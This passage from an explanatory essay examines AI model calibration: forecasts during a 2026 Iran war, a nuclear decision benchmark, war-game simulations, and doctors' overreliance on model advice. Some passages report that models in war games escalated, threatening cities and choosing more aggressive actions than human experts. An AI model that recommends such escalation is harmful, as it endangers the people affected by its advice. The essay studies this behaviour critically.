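| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 | 78% | 87% | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.73 | 81% | 81% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 71% | 76% | 0.17 |

None of the five models was noticeably overconfident. When they were at least 80% confident, they were right 111 times out of 121. Kimi came third on the published score but had the best Brier score, because the published score penalised its cautious forecasts.

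This result is better than that of the models in Nel's test, which answered prediction-market questions without any news. But many of the war questions were fairly easy, such as whether other countries would start evacuating their citizens after the United States had begun to, or whether gas prices would rise after Qatar stopped production. Because of the hard-easy effect, good average calibration on this set is weak evidence of good calibration on the hard questions.

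Grouping the questions by subject shows the problem.

| Subject | Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 77% | 88% |
| Energy and shipping | 9 | 83% | 91% |
| Politics and leadership | 7 | 77% | 80% |
| Spread of the war | 13 | 80% | 71% |

The models were underconfident about the outbreak and overconfident about whether the war would spread, which is one of the main things a government would want to know. Their confidence was about 80% for both. Similarly, the American internists were nearly as confident about hard cases as about easy ones.

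### Why the result is weaker than it looks

Three questions account for 14 of the 18 wrong answers about the spread of the war. All five models were wrong on two of them. One was whether Iran was likely to withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. The models gave this a probability of between 66% and 95%, and it hadn't happened when the researchers checked. The other was whether American ground troops could enter the war. If the models' errors had been independent, all five would almost never have been wrong together. A government that consulted several models would have been falsely reassured by their agreement.

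But some of these answers may have been early rather than wrong. The questions set no time limit, and several asked whether something "could" happen. A model that gives a 70% chance of Iran leaving a treaty at some point during a long crisis isn't necessarily wrong just because Iran hasn't left within a fortnight. The researchers say that "not yet" shouldn't be read as "no", but the scoring method doesn't distinguish between the two.

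Forty-two questions are also too few for precise results. Even if the questions were independent, chance alone would typically shift a model's accuracy by about six points, and questions about the same war aren't. The researchers asked each question only once.

A more serious problem is that some later news seems to have got into the articles. Claude gave a 95% chance that Iran would retaliate for the first strikes on 28 February. But its full answer, printed in the study, mentions that Iran had already fired missiles at American bases and had chosen a new supreme leader, an event the study's timeline puts on 3 March. Claude had apparently read about the retaliation it was asked to predict. News sites often update articles under their original date, and the researchers may have downloaded updated versions. In the other four printed answers, retaliation is still a future event, so it isn't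 clear how many forecasts this affected.

The study ended while the war was still going on, but later events allow one more comparison. On 6 March, GPT-5.4 expected the first real easing of the fighting in two to four weeks, and Qwen and Kimi expected it in four to eight. Gemini thought hostilities would take three to six months to stop. According to ACAPS's *Four scenarios for the US Israel Iran regional conflict* (2026), a truce paused the conflict on 8 April, nearly five weeks after these forecasts, and the two sides later extended it. Qwen and Kimi were right, and GPT-5.4 was slightly early. This is weak evidence, though, because the forecasts gave no probabilities and "easing" could mean several things.

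### The same question, five times

Both studies recorded only one answer to each question, but a model may answer differently if asked again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 nuclear scenarios. Varying the countries and wording brought the total to 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times with the options in random order. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers matched on only 43% of prompts.

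The inconsistency is less severe than it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer about 84% of the time on every prompt would give the same answer in all five runs on only about 43% of prompts. Such a model would give at least four matching answers on about 83% of prompts, but the real figure was 67%. The models must therefore have been quite stable on some prompts and very unstable on others.

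The scenarios have no correct answers, so the benchmark can't show whether the models were calibrated. It does give officials a reason to ask a model the same question more than once. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, a single answer hides how much its advice varies. Even if every run gave the same advice, that wouldn't prove the advice was good.

A simulation's settings can also change its outcome. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a war game in which Mistral 7B played eight countries. Turning the model's randomness setting down almost to zero cut its average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think about ways to calm the crisis before acting cut the score by 57%. A forecaster who had seen such a model only without these changes would overestimate its aggression with them. Payne's models also reflected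 before every move and still escalated, so what a model is told to think about probably matters more than whether it reflects first.

Researchers have compared models' decisions with those of human experts, but not their forecasts. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier simulated conflict between the United States and China in which models could choose more aggressive actions than national security experts did. The models' choices also shifted when details of the scenario changed. A more aggressive player may predict its opponent well or badly, so we can't infer from these choices whether the experts or the models were better calibrated.

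### Is it only a game?

A model might threaten cities in a simulation because it treats the scenario as a strategy game and plays to win. It might behave differently if it treated the danger to people's lives as real. This worry is reasonable because Payne's rules rewarded territory and nobody could be hurt.

The same doubt applies to human war games. Officers who play them also know that nobody will die, and some probably take risks they would avoid in a real crisis. But human players bring real experience of commanding troops or advising ministers, and researchers can question them afterwards about their decisions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that this is the main value of war games. In their view, games between models provide evidence about models but little about how people would behave. They also suspect that models escalate partly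 because their training data includes books and official statements about nuclear strategy, which discuss threats and resolve far more than ways of backing down.

The objection is much stronger against the models' decisions than against their forecasts. Even if a model doesn't take the game seriously, we can check its forecast against the move its opponent makes. Recognising the game should even make it easier for a model to predict another player who is trying to win. The misses in Payne's games are therefore real forecasting errors, but they can't show how well the models would predict a human leader, who may be frightened of nuclear war in a way that the opponents in these games were not.

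Using a real war doesn't fully remove the doubt. In Li and colleagues' study, Qwen began its printed answer by describing the articles as "simulated future news from 2026", then wrote a reminder to treat them as reality. News of a war that began after a model's training looks much like an invented scenario to the model, so it could also mistake an actual emergency for a simulation when an official consults it.

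Simulations can still be useful without good probabilities. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that AI could help leaders explore how a crisis might run out of control. A government that saw a restrained opponent strike on the last turn of a simulation could prepare for that possibility without knowing how likely it was. Researchers could test the models' probabilities by asking for a percentage for each possible move instead of a single guess. They could also ask human players in the same games for percentages, and score both sets of forecasts against what the opponents did.

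## Do a person and a model correct each other's overconfidence?

Comparing a person's answer with a model's helps when the two make different mistakes and their confidence shows which to believe. In several medical trials, doctors did better with a model than without one. But they also copied many of the model's errors, and displaying the model's confidence has done little to prevent this.

### Two judges who are each right 80% of the time

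Suppose a doctor and a model answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient needs surgery tonight. Each is right 80% of the time but always 90% sure, so each is 10 points overconfident. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the questions (0.2 × 0.2). If their errors overlap strongly, both might be wrong on 16%.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
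| Both right | 64% | 76% |
| Only one right | 32% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 16% |
| Chance they are right when they agree | 94% | 83% |

A hospital that tosses a coin whenever the two judges disagree will be right 80% of the time in either column, the same as with one judge. To do better, it needs a way to tell which judge is more likely to be right. Suppose their confidence varied, and the judge who was right was also the more confident one in three out of four disagreements. Following the more confident judge would then raise accuracy to 88% with independent errors, but only to 82% with overlapping ones.

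Averaging the person's and the model's probabilities can improve calibration even if nobody knows which of them is right. If each is 90% sure of one of two possible answers, the average is 90% when they agree and 50% when they disagree. With independent errors, averaging turns 10 points of overconfidence into about 3 points of underconfidence and cuts the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.12. With overlapping errors, the average is still 7 points overconfident and the Brier score only falls to 0.16. A hospital that wrongly assumes the errors are independent will be 94% confident in the answers they agree on, when only 83% of those answers are correct.

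### How errors come to overlap

People's and models' errors overlap more on some tasks than on others. Cash and colleagues found that people and ChatGPT were overconfident about the same sketches but about different trivia questions.

In medicine, there is reason to expect clinicians and models to make many of the same errors. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, describes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. This could happen partly because models make some typically human mistakes. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested models on written cases designed around ten cognitive biases and found that the models were prone to biases similar to people's. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives the example of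 a patient with a history of epilepsy who collapses and whose heart tracing shows a complete heart block. A model focuses on the epilepsy and diagnoses a seizure, a mistake a tired doctor could easily make too.

A person can also pass an error to the model through a question. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* warns that models may reinforce a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis because they are so sensitive to wording. In a public emergency, everyone may start from the same bad information. In *Beyond Mankind, Self-Illusion and Medical Expertise of Artificial Intelligence*, Claessens, Claessens and colleagues (2026) recall their survey of more than 2,000 people in Monaco in spring 2020. Respondents were very sure of their answers about COVID-19 but often wrong, whatever their scientific background. A model that searched the same news could have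 made the same mistakes.

Even if their errors start out independent, the doctor may copy the model's. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The inexperienced group was therefore wrong on 80% of the cases the supposed AI got wrong, the same overlap as in the second column of the table.

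Other trials found smaller but still substantial effects. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that 457 American clinicians judging cases of acute respiratory failure became 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used hardly helped.

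Training didn't fully protect doctors either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half of them received AI suggestions with errors planted in three of the cases. In one, the AI misdiagnosed a muscle disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never received. Bihorac reports average reasoning scores of 73.3% with the flawed suggestions and 84.9% with accurate ones. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 23 points. Doctors who read the errors may have lost more, because consulting the AI was optional and only about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

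These trials included far more errors than a good model would make, and in two of them the researchers planted the errors. The trials show what happens when a model is wrong, but not how often models will be wrong.

### "It's definitely"

A doctor might still catch the model's errors if the model sounded less sure when it was wrong. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, first tested whether models do this. They asked three models from 2024 to answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages and to add a phrase such as "I think" or "It's definitely" to each answer. Native or advanced speakers rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and the researchers trained classifiers on these ratings to label the other models' phrases. Across languages, GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its most certain-sounding answers, and Llama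 3.1 8B was wrong in 49%.

They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs, English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw very hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…". They said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The last two columns show the share of strong answers people relied on, multiplied by the share that were wrong.

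| Language | Relied on strong wording | Relied on and wrong, GPT-4o | Relied on and wrong, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 7% | 25% |
| French | 55% | 9% | 34% |
| German | 62% | 10% | 48% |
| Japanese | 79% | 12% | 55% |

For GPT-4o, this is weaker evidence of overreliance than the title suggests. If an adviser's most certain answers are right 85% of the time, relying on two-thirds of them may be sensible, depending on how long it takes to check an answer. For the small Llama model, that much reliance is clearly excessive. The products also combine error rates from one set of questions with reliance rates from another, and they are accurate only if people trust wrong answers as readily as right ones.

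The results for hedged answers are more worrying. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak, but the Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, which partly offset the extra caution. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely even more on answers with no expression of confidence than on emphatic ones, and models usually give such answers unless asked how sure they are.

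### Putting a number on the screen

People disagree about what a confidence percentage means, even though percentages should be harder to misread than phrases. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots in *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and others as how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

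Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with different indicators, including confidence percentages, labels and sources. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

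In Villavicencio, Pan and Wang's *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that was right on four of them. The model's answers either came with no uncertainty information or showed it in one of three ways: a bar with one percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on uncertain words. The single percentage made people less confident in their own answers without making them agree with the model more. Highlighting words made them agree with it more, and percentages for each step made them check other sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

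Lower confidence is an improvement if people were overconfident, so the single percentage may have helped calibration. But accuracy didn't rise, so the percentage can't have helped people much in telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. That may be partly because the researchers deliberately kept the model's overconfident figures.

Asking a model for a number can even hide uncertainty that would show in a worded answer. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly signalled certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to choose a number, which was usually the top of the scale. A number is better than a phrase only when it is based on a real estimate, like the one made before the Bay of Pigs.

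People respond to a model's confidence figures to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. Explaining the AI's uncertainty made no difference. General warnings seem to affect people's trust in models more than their confidence in their own judgment. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that warnings lowered people's trust in models for health information but left them about as confident that they knew when to rely on one.

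### When there is no time to check

People may defer to a model somewhat more when they are in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people working with AI on tissue images gave its advice a weight of 0.48 without a deadline and 0.54 with one, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. People with more clinical experience gave it less weight. The increase under a deadline is small, and it would help if the advice was better than people's own first estimates.

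A deadline may also make people stick with whichever judgment came first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on AI support in emergency medicine, reviews a study in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and were more likely to change it when they had more time. In another study, showing the AI's recommendation first sped up decisions under time pressure, with about the same accuracy. In an emergency, seeing the model's answer first saves time, but it makes the doctor's opinion less independent, so her agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

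Higher stakes don't reliably make people more careful with a model's advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deferred more to wrong AI advice, though this was only a trend. Those who took longer rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to suspend judgment. Paying them for accuracy made them override the advice more often but didn't restore that willingness.

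Consulting several models may add to the pressure. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that unanimous advice from several AIs led people to conform and rely on it too much, while a dissenting AI reduced both effects. Relying on unanimous advice is risky because models can share the same mistakes, as they did in the forecasts about the Iran war.

### Where pairing works

Despite these problems, doctors with a model often do better than doctors without one. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a trial in which 58 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases. Those with a language model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone did even better overall, but the physicians with the model beat it in about a third of the cases. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots enhance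 physician decision making but don't replace it* reports an American study of treatment decisions in which doctors with a chatbot did better than doctors with ordinary resources and about as well as the chatbot alone.

Working with a model doesn't necessarily improve a person's judgment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial in which GPT-4 did well alone, but access to it didn't significantly improve doctors' reasoning.

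An essay in *JAMA* from August 2026 argues that where a model is better than people, human correction is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as quoted by Medical Economics. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay draws on 106 experiments in which pairing people with a model tended to help where the people were better and hurt where the model was better.

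A weaker partner can make a pair less accurate than the stronger partner alone. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 70%, with independent errors on yes-or-no questions. They disagree on 34% of the questions, and the model is right in 79% of those disagreements. To improve on the model alone, the doctor has to pick the right side in more than 79% of them. If she picks at random, the pair will be right only 80% of the time. The same arithmetic applies in reverse when the doctor is the better judge, but her habit of trusting herself then helps.

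These results all concern accuracy or reasoning scores, and a pair can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. If a doctor's accuracy rises from 60% to 70% with a model's help while her confidence rises from 70% to 90%, her overconfidence doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points.

In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model and two specialists predicted which intensive care patients would later lose blood supply to part of the brain after a burst aneurysm. The model called the risk low in 22% of its assessments, and the specialists did so in about 40% of theirs. The model gave false reassurance less often than the specialists by the later stages, but it also raised more false alarms. Because they tended to make different errors, the specialists could have used the model's warnings as a reason to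 reconsider. But the model's confidence would rarely have settled a disagreement, since it averaged about 74 when the model was right and 73 when it was wrong.

### Asking only about the hard cases

A model that is calibrated on average can mislead someone who consults it mainly when she is stuck. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to its answers in 1,000 emergency cases. It is right in 855 of the 900 routine cases and 45 of the 100 hard ones, or 900 in total, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. A nurse asks the model about all 100 hard cases but only 100 of the routine ones, and handles the rest alone. At the same rates, the model is right in 95 + 45 = 140 of those 200 cases, or 70%. It is 20 points overconfident on the cases she asks about, although neither the model nor the hospital's patients have changed.

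People rely on AI most when they are unsure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI. People adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when their own confidence was lowest and 36% when it was highest. This is sensible if different cases are hard for people and the AI, but it does little good if the same cases are hard for both.

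Models can be least accurate on the most urgent cases. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases* found that models correctly diagnosed two conditions every time, but acute limb ischaemia, a sudden loss of blood supply to a limb, in only 47% of cases. Their treatment plans for it were unsafe 53% of the time, compared with 3% to 17% for the other conditions. A surgeon who knew only the models' average accuracy would trust them too much when a patient was at risk of losing a limb.

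Disagreement selects difficult cases too. Suppose the model's 90% is accurate, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time independently reaches the opposite answer to a yes-or-no question. The chance that the model is right is then

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%.

The model is still more likely to be right, but a doctor who defers to it because the screen shows 90% is ignoring her own opinion, which is also evidence. She can use that evidence only if she forms her opinion before she looks at the screen.
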